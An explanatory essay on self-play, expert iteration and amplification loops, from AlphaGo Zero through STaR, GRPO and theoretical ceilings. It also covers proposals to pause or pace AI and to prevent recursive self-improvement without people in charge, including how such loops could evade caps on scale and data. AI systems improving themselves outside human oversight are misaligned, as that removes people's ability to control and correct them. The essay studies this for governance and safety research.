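# Self-play and amplification loops: can AI train itself past human level without new human data?

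## The question and the argument behind it

A self-play or amplification loop trains an AI system on material it produces itself. The system spends extra computation on a problem and finds a better answer than it would have given immediately. Training then adjusts the system to give the better answer right away, and the next cycle starts from that improved ability. The best-known example is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which in 2017 surpassed every human Go player without learning from any human games. Language models instead began by imitating text that people wrote. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a language model that reasons at length before it answers, and researchers have since asked whether such models could improve the way AlphaGo Zero did, and where the improvement would stop.

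### The parts of a loop

A policy is a function that maps a situation to a choice. In Go, the situation is a board position and the choice is a move. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the choice is what to write next. In both cases the function is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights (or parameters), which training adjusts.

A language model gets its first useful weights from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text and becomes a base model. The next stage is reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes it as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants. The model being trained, called the policy, makes attempts, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes the choices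 that led to high rewards more likely. The reward can be 1 for a win and −1 for a loss in Go, or 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else in mathematics.

That number can come from a verifier, which is an exact, automatic check of an outcome, such as the rules of Go, a program that checks formal proofs, or a suite of software tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on the answers that a verifier accepts. Where no verifier exists, developers can use a learned judge, a model that scores answers and can be wrong.

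Amplification means using more computation to get better answers from a policy without changing its weights. A Go program can look many moves ahead. A language model can reason for longer, or write a hundred answers and keep one that passes a check. Distillation then trains a policy to give the slower process's answers directly. Engineers often use the word for copying a large network into a small one, but in these loops it means getting the same answers with less computation, and the network can stay the same size. Expert iteration alternates the two steps, searching for better answers and then training the policy to imitate them. It becomes self-play when the model also supplies its own opponents or problems.

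Pass@k, a very common measure in this literature, is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample has an independent chance p of being right, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that gets a problem right 5% of the time therefore has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 tries. Pass@1 measures the model's accuracy on its first attempt, while pass@50 measures the share of problems it could solve given 50 attempts and a way to pick out a correct one.

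### Why the question arises

Some people who worry about advanced AI want to pause its development once it reaches human level. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, gives their two reasons: AI will not be catastrophically dangerous until it passes human level, and human-level AI will help with safety research. They hope to hold AI at that level while researchers use it to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Dickens thinks this is a mistake and would pause as soon as possible. AI that can speed up safety research can also speed up capabilities research, and probably more so, because gains in capability are easier to measure.

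Other proposals are also concerned with time but don't name human level as the place to stop. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, argued in early 2026 for restraint on capabilities to give alignment research time, including research done by AI systems themselves. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slower gains in capability so that risk prevention can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a stop or a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but wants speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people in charge. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits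 could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that the post does not name a first limit or anyone to check that labs respect it.

A working loop would complicate any of these plans. If an agreement stopped developers from training larger networks and collecting new data, a lab could still run its existing model for months on problems with checkable answers and train it on its successes. If that works, the model becomes more capable without a larger network or newly collected data. Carlsmith lists the related difficulty of verifiably restricting research on algorithms among the reasons to doubt that a halt could last for decades.

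The choice of measure also matters. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan points out that this score describes the raw pretrained model and does not depend on reinforcement learning. A loop that ran entirely after pretraining could therefore make a model much better at mathematics without changing the score, unless the lab used the results in pretraining a new base model.

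### Human level, fixed scale, no new human data

People who disagree about whether AI can "train itself past human level at fixed scale without new human data" often mean different things by those words.

Human level can mean the level of a typical professional. Dickens uses it roughly this way, for AI that does most jobs at least as well as skilled humans. It can also mean the level of the best individual, such as the world champion at Go, or the level of humanity's accumulated work, which no one person could reproduce. A model can reach one of these levels while falling well short of another. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (Kidd, 2025), a January 2025 post by Ryan Kidd of the AI safety training programme MATS, gave early scores for OpenAI's o3 model. It reported 88% on a science test where 70% represents PhD-level knowledge, and a competitive programming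 rating that would have placed o3 175th in the world. So o3 was above the ordinary expert on the first test and below the best individuals on the second. Newer models score far higher, but the ambiguity remains. It matters especially for a loop, because a model can imitate the professional work and some of the best individual work in its pretraining text, but it can't imitate results that nobody has reached.

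In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord acknowledges that AI is much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others, and suggests considering one job at a time. One can then ask whether the first systems to outperform people at that job cost more to run than a human wage.

Fixed scale can refer to the network's size, to its training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training it), or to the available hardware. Ord's approximation for the compute that an AI system uses over its lifetime helps to keep them apart:

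C ≈ ND + C_post + dNI

N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in pretraining, C_post the compute for everything between pretraining and release, d the number of answers the system gives, and I the number of tokens per answer. For a model of GPT-4's class, Ord takes N as about 10^12, D as 10^13 and I as 10^3, so answering questions uses more compute than pretraining after about ten billion answers. A loop that holds N constant uses its compute in the middle term, C_post, which a constant N does not limit. A lab could keep its network the same size and still use a hundred times the training compute. A cap on training compute would limit this if it counted the searching as well as the pretraining. On fixed hardware, total compute keeps growing, but slowly, because the same chips can run for another year. A loop in which each step needs ten times as much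 compute as the last would soon stall on fixed hardware, even if the network never needed another parameter.

In the strict sense, "no new human data" means no human examples at all. AlphaGo Zero met this standard because it started from the rules of the game. No language model with ordinary pretraining can meet it, since its base model learned from human writing. A weaker sense is that people contribute no problems or solutions after pretraining. The weakest is that no person grades the answers. A question from the discussion under Kidd's post shows how easily training can meet the weakest sense without meeting the second. Suppose the task is to count the solutions of x³ + y³ + xyz = 0 modulo 17^17. A program can grade the model's answer only if it has the right answer to compare it with. If a mathematician supplies that answer, the training still uses new human data, even though no person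 does the grading.

Outside knowledge can also enter from a stronger model. Another participant in that discussion called it "a little bit of a cheat" that rStar-Math, a method for improving small math models over several rounds, began by distilling from a much larger one. Such gains show that a student model can learn from a teacher, but they are weak evidence about what a model can do alone.

### How Kidd and Gwern put the idea

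Kidd's post dealt mainly with the cost of running AI. OpenAI had shown that each tenfold increase in the computation o1 spent on answering raised its accuracy on a mathematics competition by about the same number of points. Kidd inferred that a smaller model using more computation per answer could substitute for a larger one. This seemed mildly reassuring, because if the first human-level systems cost around a thousand times more to run than people had expected, their owners could not immediately release millions of cheap copies.

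The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that this left out the main use of such a model. Gwern argued that much of the point of o1 was to produce training data for its successor. When o1 eventually reaches the right answer to a hard problem, engineers can cut the dead ends from its reasoning and train o3 on the clean version, which improves o3's initial guesses. The high running cost then becomes a reason to keep the model in-house. The lab keeps training and distilling until the cost of running a better model falls from a hundred times the ordinary price to ten times, and finally to less than the ordinary price. Gwern cited AlphaGo Zero as a precedent because its final network was both superhuman and cheap to run.

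Gwern did not think search alone could do this. Extra computation at the time of answering is "a stimulant drug that juices your score immediately, but asymptotes hard", and after that only a smarter model can improve the search. If searching longer were enough, Gwern argued, computers would have solved chess in the 1960s, since they could already examine more positions per second than a grandmaster. The loop uses the search's results to produce the smarter model.

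This account of how OpenAI built o3 was conjecture, and Ord still treated it as a suggestion a month later. The mechanism could work even if OpenAI did not build o3 this way. Ord describes the same cycle of amplifying, distilling and repeating, and thinks it is a plausible route to a rapid rise in general ability, but adds that it is "not at all clear whether this would work".

### The argument in four premises

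The case for a loop that outruns human level can be set out as follows.

1. Extra computation gets better answers from the same policy.
2. Training can put that gain into the weights of a network of the same size.
3. Some signal separates better answers from worse ones without people.
4. The rounds keep paying past human level in the fields that matter.

If all four are true, then freezing the size of networks and the supply of human data does not freeze what AI can do.

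Premise 1 has the most direct support, from o1's curve and others like it. Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in computation per answer improves performance about as much as a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in pretraining computation. A model that took 10^24 operations to train, running with 10,000 times its usual computation, would then perform roughly like one that took 10^27 (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). But the gains are largest on tasks whose solutions can be checked objectively and on tasks that take people a long time, and with many techniques, more computation eventually stops helping.

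The replies to Gwern disagreed about premise 2. One held that each round trains a base model with more parameters on the previous round's outputs. If so, the loop is a way to make good use of larger networks, and a limit on size would stop it. Another held that o1 and o3 shared a single base model, GPT-4o, and that o3 cost more to run because it searched more widely. Nobody in the exchange knew the models' sizes. Ord also names rapidly growing parameter counts as one way the process could fail. A further doubt is whether training gives the model new abilities. Training might raise pass@1 without changing pass@k at large k. The model would then be more reliable at things it could already do, and the loop would stop producing gains once the first attempt was as good as the best of many.

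Premise 3 drew the sharpest objection. A game of Go ends in a win or a loss, and a computer can check a formal proof, but a summary of a book or a proof in ordinary English has no such test. One participant proposed using a model to judge which steps matter to a correct answer. Another objected that if the judge is itself a model, the loop cannot improve past the knowledge already in that model. The usual reply appeals to the generation-verification gap, the extent to which a model is better at telling good answers from bad than at producing good ones. Where the gap is wide, a model can improve for a while using its own judgment. Some participants looked for automatic signals in softer fields. A summary could be scored by how well a model can reconstruct the book from it, and a simulator by how accurate its predictions are. In laboratory biology, experiments provide a signal, but each prediction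 takes months to check, so making hundreds a day is of little use.

On premise 4, AlphaGo Zero shows that a plateau can lie far above human level, but we can't infer from it where a language model would plateau. A model might stall below the best individuals in one field and well beyond humanity's accumulated work in another. Participants in the discussion disagreed about which fields matter. One thought superhuman ability in mathematics, code and robotics would be enough, because such a system could build more computers and use them to take on persuasion, politics and poetry. Another agreed that mastery of code and mathematics would speed up AI research, but doubted that it would lead to superintelligence, because very few other fields have good verifiers.

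## How the loop works

Versions of the loop differ in how they amplify the policy and how they check the resulting answers. Go programs amplify the policy with tree search and check it against the result of each game, which is determined by fixed rules. Language-model training mostly relies on making repeated attempts at a problem and checking the final answer.

### Expert iteration

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) split learning to play a game into planning and generalisation. Planning means working out a good move in the current position by looking ahead. A tree search does this by following moves, replies and counter-replies through a branching tree of future positions, and it is slow because it has to examine many of them before each move. Generalisation means applying the results of the search to positions that the program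 has not searched. A neural network does this, picking a move almost instantly by using patterns it learned from other positions.

The search plays the part of the expert and the network is its apprentice. One round goes like this:

1. The expert searches a set of positions, using the apprentice's preferences to decide which branches to look at first.
2. For each position, the search produces improved move probabilities.
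3. Training adjusts the apprentice until its own probabilities are close to the improved ones.
4. The new apprentice guides the searches of the next round.

Step 4 makes the expert better too, because a better network steers the same amount of searching towards better branches. Without this step, the loop would be ordinary imitation, and the apprentice could at best catch up with a fixed expert.

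The gain from one round depends on how much better the search plays than the network alone, and on how much of that difference training can transfer to the network. The network stops improving if the search no longer plays better than it does, or if the network is too small to learn what the search found.

Anthony, Tian and Barber trained the apprentice on how the expert's search effort was distributed across moves, rather than on its chosen move alone. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), restating the method in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, point out that the chosen move records only the final decision, while the full distribution preserves how much support each alternative had. Training on the distribution therefore gives the apprentice a different target for a close second choice than for a blunder.

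### AlphaGo Zero

The first version of AlphaGo combined neural networks with tree search, but it learned its moves from human experts and used search only after training. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues put the search inside the training loop and started from random weights.

AlphaGo Zero has one network with two outputs:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

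Here s is the board position and θ is the network's weights. The vector p gives a probability for each legal move, and the number v estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

Before each move in a training game, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds. For every move a in every position s of the search tree, it stores the network's prior probability P(s,a), the number of visits so far N(s,a), and the average value Q(s,a) of the positions that those visits reached. A simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest score:

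score(s,a) = Q(s,a) + U(s,a)

U(s,a) = c · P(s,a) · √(total visits to s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q is the estimated value of a move, and U is an exploration bonus weighted by the constant c. The bonus is larger for moves to which the network assigns a high probability, and it shrinks each time the search visits the move. The search therefore mostly follows the network's probabilities at first, then the values it has found.

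When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. The program adds the position to the tree and passes the value v back along the path, updating N and Q for each move. Earlier Go programs judged such positions partly by playing fast games from them to the end, but AlphaGo Zero relies on v instead.

After the last simulation, the visit counts become a new set of move probabilities, π:

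π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(b)^(1/τ)

When the temperature τ is 1, π(a) is the share of visits that went to move a. The program uses this setting for the first 30 moves of a training game to vary the openings. After that it lowers τ almost to zero, so it plays the most-visited move. The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the result z, which is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Every position in the game yields a training example (s, π, z).

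Training minimises this loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the winner. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities p equal the search's probabilities π. The third discourages large weights, which reduces overfitting. So the network learns to pick moves by imitating the search and to judge positions by predicting the results of real games. Silver and colleagues describe the whole procedure as a form of policy iteration, a classic algorithm that alternates between estimating how good a policy is and using the estimate to improve it.

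A bad update could spoil the next batch of data, so the team added a test. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the current best one. It had to win more than 55% of them to take over generating training games. The best network played 25,000 games per batch, and training used positions from the latest 500,000 games.

The first full run lasted about three days. It was "fixed scale" only in the sense that the network stayed the same size throughout, and it used a lot of computation. The program played 4.9 million games with 1,600 simulations per move, which comes to roughly 1.6 trillion simulations if a game lasts about 200 moves. Humans supplied the rules, a scoring method, a network shaped to fit the board, and the fact that a rotated or reflected position is equivalent to the original.

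### One position with three legal moves

A small example shows how the search can override the network's first choice. Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C. The network gives A a much higher probability than the others, but looking ahead would show that C is best. To keep the arithmetic simple, let c = 1, let the search run 100 simulations, and let every simulation through a given move return the same value. (In a real search, the values change as the tree gets deeper.) Untried moves start with Q = 0.

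| Move | Prior P | Value found by looking ahead | Visits | New target π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.2 | 19 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.1 | 7 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.5 | 74 | 0.74 |

The first 16 simulations follow the network's preferences, with 12 going to A and 4 to B. By then, A's bonus has fallen to 0.6 × 4/13, or about 0.18, giving it a score of 0.38. B scores 0.34. C has no visits, so its bonus has grown to 0.1 × 4/1 = 0.40, and the 17th simulation tries it. That simulation returns a value of 0.5, higher than any found so far, and most of the remaining simulations go to C.

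Training now moves the network's probabilities from (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) towards (0.19, 0.07, 0.74). The second term of the loss starts at 1.89 and would fall to 0.72 if the network matched the target exactly. With an exact match, another 100 simulations from the same position would send about 94 to C. In practice, the network moves only part of the way, because the same weights have to serve millions of positions. Because the weights are shared, what the network learns here can also apply to similar positions that the program never searched.

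The example also shows how the loop can get stuck. Suppose the network had learned to give A a probability of 1 and the other moves 0. C's bonus would then be zero however long the search ran, and C's score would stay at 0 while A's never fell below 0.2. The search would send every simulation to A, and the network would be trained to repeat the probabilities it already gave. Silver and colleagues guarded against this by mixing random noise, with a weight of 25%, into the prior at the start of each search, so that the search might try any move. If a move is bad, the search soon turns to others because that move's value is low.

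### Amplification without a game tree

The slow process in the loop can be something other than tree search. Paul Christiano (2019), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, first published in October 2017, generalizes it to any scheme that calls a policy many times to reach a better judgment than one call would give. Training then teaches the policy to reach that judgment directly. The amplified version improves along with the policy it is built from, so the policy "chases this moving target". In AlphaGo Zero, the policy is the network and the scheme is tree search. In another system, the policy might answer questions, and the scheme might break a hard question into parts for the policy to answer separately. The scheme could also let the policy work on one problem for many steps with a record of its thoughts.

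Christiano describes AlphaGo Zero as converging towards a fixed point of a policy-improvement operator. The operator is a procedure that takes in one policy and returns a better one. A fixed point is a policy that the procedure returns unchanged. In the example above, the network reaches one when it gives all its probability to C. Without the noise, always playing A is also a fixed point, so convergence alone does not guarantee a good final policy.

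Christiano's interest in the idea came from safety. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and nobody knows how to write one that faithfully captures what people want. If an amplification step could make a policy more capable without changing its aims, repeating that step would produce a powerful system with the original aims. Christiano doubts that tree search in pursuit of a simple real-world goal would preserve a policy's aims, but thinks that letting a well-intentioned policy think for longer might. A commenter, Ofer, objected that the training step is also a danger, since ordinary supervised learning doesn't guarantee that the new policy has the old one's aims.

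Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the general idea into an algorithm that they call iterated amplification. A human expert H works with several copies of a model X. Take the question of whether the Eiffel Tower is more than twice as tall as the Great Pyramid. H asks one copy for the height of the tower and another for the height of the pyramid, then compares the two. Four processes run at the same time:

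1. H answers questions with the help of X, and the system records each subquestion and each final answer.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to imitate the way H breaks questions up and combines the replies.
3. H′ takes over H's role and works with X to answer many more questions.
4. X learns to give the resulting answers directly, without subquestions.

At the start X replies at random, so H gets no useful help and can answer only easy questions. X learns those answers. H can then use them to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those answers too. If each question leads to three subquestions and there are ten levels, the final answer depends on 3^10, or about 59,000, questions at the bottom. X doesn't do all that work when it answers, because each round trains it to skip one level. The method assumes that people can break hard questions into easier ones, and Christiano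 and colleagues tested it only on small computational problems where a program could take the human's place.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* identifies a key difference between iterated amplification and expert iteration, which is that iterated amplification has no external objective. In expert iteration, the search optimises such an objective, for example winning. In iterated amplification, what counts as a good answer depends entirely on how H, the human expert, divides up questions and combines the replies, so a person has to take part. The method therefore does not satisfy the strict sense of "no new human data", although H′, a model trained to imitate H, reduces how often the person has to work.

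This loop is less secure than AlphaGo Zero's because it has no external objective. In the comments on Christiano's post, Charlie Steiner noted that someone eventually wins a game of Go, which keeps the move probabilities tied to reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general, and more likely to be stable. Another commenter suggested that iterated amplification is also grounded, because at the lowest level the human answers without help from the model. Steiner agreed that this holds for collecting training data, but replied that a simulated game has a winner even if both sides play badly or at random. A question-answering system gets no such signal. If X answers that the Great Pyramid is 200 metres tall, H will conclude that the tower is less than twice as tall, and X will learn that conclusion. Nothing in the loop corrects the error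 unless H knows better.

### Sample, filter, train

Most loops for language models restore the grounding by using problems whose answers a program can check. Instead of using tree search, they usually ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in how it picks each word. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, sums up the approach as "check the destination, skip the path". Because a program can recognise a correct answer, people don't have to demonstrate the reasoning that leads to it.

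Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) described an early version of the loop in *STaR*. They started with a pretrained model, a large set of questions with known answers, and about ten examples of step-by-step reasoning. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer for each question. They discarded every attempt that ended in a wrong answer, trained the model on the rest, and used the improved model to generate the next round of training data, repeating the process until the gains stopped. To limit overfitting, they restarted each round of training from the original pretrained weights.

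The filter looks crude, but Zelikman and colleagues show that it approximates a standard form of reinforcement learning. To raise the average reward, training should make each sampled attempt more likely in proportion to its reward:

gradient of average reward = average of [reward × ∇ log p(attempt)]

Wrong attempts have a reward of zero, so they drop out of the average, and this has the same effect as throwing them away.

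However, the filter checks only the answer. Zelikman and colleagues assume that reasoning that leads to a correct answer is better, on average, than reasoning that doesn't. One of their tests used questions with five answer choices. A blind guess on these passes the filter 20% of the time, and the model is then trained on whatever reasoning came before the guess.

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, scaled the recipe up on Google's PaLM 2 models. Their version, ReST^EM, simplifies an earlier method called ReST (Reinforced Self-Training). It samples 32 solutions to each mathematics problem or 64 to each programming problem, and keeps up to ten correct ones so that easy problems don't dominate the training data. The mathematics behind it gives a precise counterpart to AlphaGo Zero's π. With a reward of 0 or 1, the ideal training target for a question is

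q(y) = p(y) / (chance that the model answers correctly)

for every correct solution y, and zero for every wrong one. If the model succeeds 5% of the time, the target makes each correct solution 20 times as likely as before. It keeps their relative proportions and contains no solution that the model could not already have written. New solutions can appear only because training on these changes the model's behaviour more widely.

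Singh and colleagues also tested whether repeating the loop improves results more than taking many samples in a single round. After three rounds, their largest model solved 41.9% of the test problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. A single round with three times as many samples per problem reached 40.3%. Sampling again from the improved model therefore helped, but only by 1.6 percentage points. On the programming problems, a second round made test results worse, which Singh and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a training set of only 2,342 problems.

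Singh and colleagues also found that a model did better when trained on its own solutions to about 5,000 questions, one per question, than when trained on human-written solutions to the same questions. People still supplied the problems and the means of checking the answers, so this loop uses "no new human data" only in the weakest sense, that no person grades the answers.

RLVR, a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, is a close relative of these methods. It uses the same kind of check, but updates the model continually instead of collecting a large batch of samples from a fixed model before each round of training. It can also learn from failures. A popular algorithm called GRPO, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites as part of DeepSeek's R1 model, samples a group of answers to each question and compares them with one another. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking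 Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how it uses the average and spread of the group's rewards to work out each answer's advantage, which sets how strongly training pushes for or against it:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 3 of 64 answers are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about +4.5 and each wrong one about −0.2. Training makes the three correct answers much more likely and the 61 wrong ones slightly less likely.

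Games can also provide training text for language models. Molfetta and colleagues first trained separate networks to play board games against themselves, then turned the search records into written reasoning that compared the best move with an alternative and gave the opponent's likely reply. Training a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on this text raised its average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 24.1 to 36.6, although the size of the gain depended on the model. The result shows that training on search records can improve skills beyond the game, but not that a language model can build a game-playing expert itself, because separate networks did the searching.

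### When every sample is wrong

All of these methods need at least one correct answer to learn from. With the reward formula from STaR, a question that the model always gets wrong contributes nothing. GRPO has the same problem, because when all 64 answers score zero, each one equals the group average and every advantage is zero. (A question that the model always gets right teaches it nothing either.)

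The key quantity is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which *F-GRPO* (2026) calls the per-prompt success probability. The table gives the result of the pass@k formula for several values of this probability, with 64 attempts per batch.

| Success rate per attempt | Average number correct in 64 | Chance of at least one correct | Attempts needed for a 96% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.2 | 96% | 64 |
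| 1% | 0.64 | 47% | about 330 |
| 0.1% | 0.064 | 6% | about 3,300 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000064 | 0.006% | about 3.3 million |

At a 5% success rate, nearly every batch of 64 attempts contains a correct answer the model can learn from. At one in a million, it would take about 15,600 batches to expect a single correct answer. A failed batch brings the model no closer to success, because the verifier's output shows only that every attempt was wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares this setting to estimating the probability of a rare event. The reward contains little noise, but positive signals may be very rare.

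Self-play in Go avoids this problem. One side wins every finished game, so even the first random games contain as many wins as losses. The opponent improves at the same rate as the player, so the games stay evenly matched. The search also provides a target for every move, while a typical verifier gives a language model one result for an entire solution. This is a large part of why AlphaGo Zero could start from random weights. A language model with random weights would write gibberish, and no verifier would accept its proofs. It needs pretraining on human text to succeed often enough for the loop to start.

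Developers can sometimes help a model learn from problems that it never solves on its own. Zelikman and colleagues gave their model the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and then trained the model on that reasoning as if there had been no hint. At first the model got fewer than 1% of two-digit additions right, and almost none with longer numbers. After 16 rounds it got 89.5% right across additions of one- to five-digit numbers. But when Singh and colleagues tried hints, they found many more solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning.

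A hint also requires that someone already knows the answer. If nobody has solved a problem, the loop has to raise the model's success rate on it indirectly, by training the model on easier problems until it has learned enough to solve the hard one.

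## What theory says about the ceiling

Researchers have proved several results about when a loop improves and where it stops. The ceilings depend on how good the search is, how well the model can judge its answers, how often it already succeeds, and how easily one problem leads to another. "Human level" does not appear in any of the proofs. The results seem to conflict mostly because they make different assumptions about these four factors.

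### Why imitating a search improves the policy

AlphaGo Zero's designers chose its search formula by hand, and for some years nobody fully understood why it worked so well. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that the search's visit counts approximately solve an optimisation problem:

choose y to maximise Σ_a y(a) Q(a) − λ · KL(p, y)

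Here p is the network's move probabilities, Q(a) is the value the search found for move a, and y is a new set of move probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when y equals p and grows as they become more different. The search therefore favors high-value moves, with a penalty for departing from p. The penalty's weight is λ = c√N / (number of moves + N), where N is the number of simulations. This weight shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so a longer search relies more on the values it found and less on p.

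In the earlier example with three legal moves, the visit shares match the exact solution to two decimal places. With 100 simulations, λ is 10/103, or about 0.097, and the exact solution gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.19, 0.07 and 0.74.

This explains why imitating the search helps. The network's own policy p is one of the candidates for y and incurs no penalty, so the best candidate must score at least as well as p. Its average value therefore cannot be lower than p's. In the example, the average value of the chosen move rises from 0.20 to 0.42.

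The guarantee measures improvement by Q, which comes partly from the network's own forecasts, so a network that misjudges positions can "improve" towards a bad move until the results of real games correct it. The proof also assumes that p gives every move some probability. Grill and colleagues add that a move the search never visits does not benefit, which matters when there are many moves and few simulations. The result covers one search of one position, so it does not show how strong the network will be when the loop stops improving it.

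### The generation-verification gap

Where a language model has no exact check on its answers, it has to rely on the generation-verification gap. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this gap into a quantity that researchers can measure. Let f be the model that writes answers, g the model that scores them, and J the average true quality of a set of answers. Write f[g] for the answers that remain after g's scores have filtered or reweighted f's output. Then

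gap(f, g) = J(f[g]) − J(f)

In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. One round of training then satisfies

J(new model) − J(f) ≥ gap(f, g) − training error

A round therefore improves the model if its answers vary in quality, its scores track that quality, and training teaches it to reproduce the filtered answers accurately enough.

Suppose a model answers 5% of questions correctly, and as a judge it accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Of the answers it accepts, 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.19), or 19%, are correct, so the gap is 14 percentage points. If the judge's error rates never changed, two more rounds would raise accuracy to 52% and then 83%. But if the judge always accepts one particular wrong answer, that answer becomes more common each round relative to the correct one, which passes only 90% of the time. Eventually the model gives that wrong answer almost every time.

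Song and colleagues found that real loops of this kind stopped improving early. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. It shrank about as quickly for models with 72 billion parameters as for models with 7 billion. The answers also became less varied, perhaps because the models settled on wrong answers to some questions.

The gap also depended on the task. On trivia questions, a 72-billion-parameter model got 41% right, but having it filter its own answers added less than one point, presumably because a model that lacks a fact can't check it either. Checking a finished sudoku is easy in principle, but even on small puzzles only the largest models gained from checking their own solutions. One of them solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering added 17 points. Even when a problem is easier to check than to solve, filtering helps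 only if the model itself can do the checking.

The models tested were from 2024 and earlier, and newer ones may go further. With some scoring methods, filtering removed a steadily larger share of the remaining errors as pretraining compute increased. But if the judge stays fixed while the writer improves, the gap narrows, because a better writer's mistakes are harder to spot.

### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, propose that a model can improve without outside information because it already contains knowledge that ordinary sampling doesn't bring out. Suppose a model begins 60% of its answers to some question with "Yes" and 40% with "No". After "Yes" it spreads its probability evenly over ten explanations, while after "No" it gives the same explanation 90% of the time. Choosing the most likely word at each step leads to "Yes" and a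 complete answer with a probability of only 6%, even though the most likely complete answer starts with "No" and has a probability of 36%.

Sharpening is training that moves probability towards the answers the model rates most highly. In Huang and colleagues' main theorems, the rating is the probability that the base model gives to the whole answer. This probability is easy to compute once an answer is written down, but finding the most likely answer can be intractable in the worst case. Huang and colleagues describe training as distilling a computationally demanding search for the highest-rated answers into the weights.

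The cost depends on a coverage coefficient:

C = average over questions of 1 / (base model's probability of its likeliest answer)

If that probability is one in a thousand for every question, C is 1,000. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that can only sample answers and look up their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to C. Sampling many answers, keeping the most likely one and training on it comes close to this minimum. Reinforcement learning designed to explore unusual answers sometimes needs far fewer samples, but the proof requires further assumptions about the structure of the models.

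Once a model gives its most likely answer almost every time, sharpening can barely change it further. In tests with seven models and six tasks, choosing the most likely of 50 sampled answers often beat choosing the most likely word at each step, so a model's confidence carries information about correctness. But where a model is confident in a wrong answer, sharpening makes it give that answer more often. This puts a ceiling on any loop that relies only on the base model's confidence. A verifier removes that particular ceiling, because training can then favour a correct answer that has a low probability under the model.

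### What sampling never finds

A verifier can reward only the answers that the model produces. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, turned this into a theorem about RLVR. The support of a model on a question is the set of correct answers to which it gives a probability above zero. They prove that

support of the trained model ⊆ support of the base model

If the base model gives a correct answer a probability of exactly zero, it never samples that answer, so the answer never earns a reward and training never makes it more likely. The trained model's pass@k therefore cannot exceed the base model's as k grows without limit.

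The proof assumes that the base model gives some answers a probability of exactly zero and that training uses only the model's own current samples. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption rarely holds. Unless the sampling settings cut off unlikely words, a language model gives every possible next word, and therefore every finite answer, a positive probability. Taken literally, the theorem rules out almost nothing, because with unlimited samples both the base model and the trained model would eventually solve every problem that has a written solution.

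Wu and colleagues therefore also prove a version for answers that are merely very unlikely. Leaving out any deliberate exploration, an update can raise the probability of such an answer to at most

e^β · (τ + √(2δ))

where τ is a small threshold, β sets how strongly the update favours rewarded answers, and δ limits how far earlier training has moved the model from its base, measured by KL divergence. This bound is loose. Even with τ and β close to zero, a δ of 0.01 permits a probability of 14%. The bound falls below 1% only when δ is under 0.00005, which means that training has hardly changed the model. Some popular training recipes have no KL penalty at all.

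A practical limit remains, because a very rare answer may never turn up in a few hundred attempts. Experiments that compare pass@k before and after training can show how often this limit matters, but they can't show that an answer is out of reach. If 8,192 samples contain no correct answer, the success rate could still be as high as 0.037%, at 95% confidence.

The argument also treats each question largely on its own. But a network uses the same weights for every question, so training on one can make an unsampled answer to another more likely.

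### A chain of easier problems

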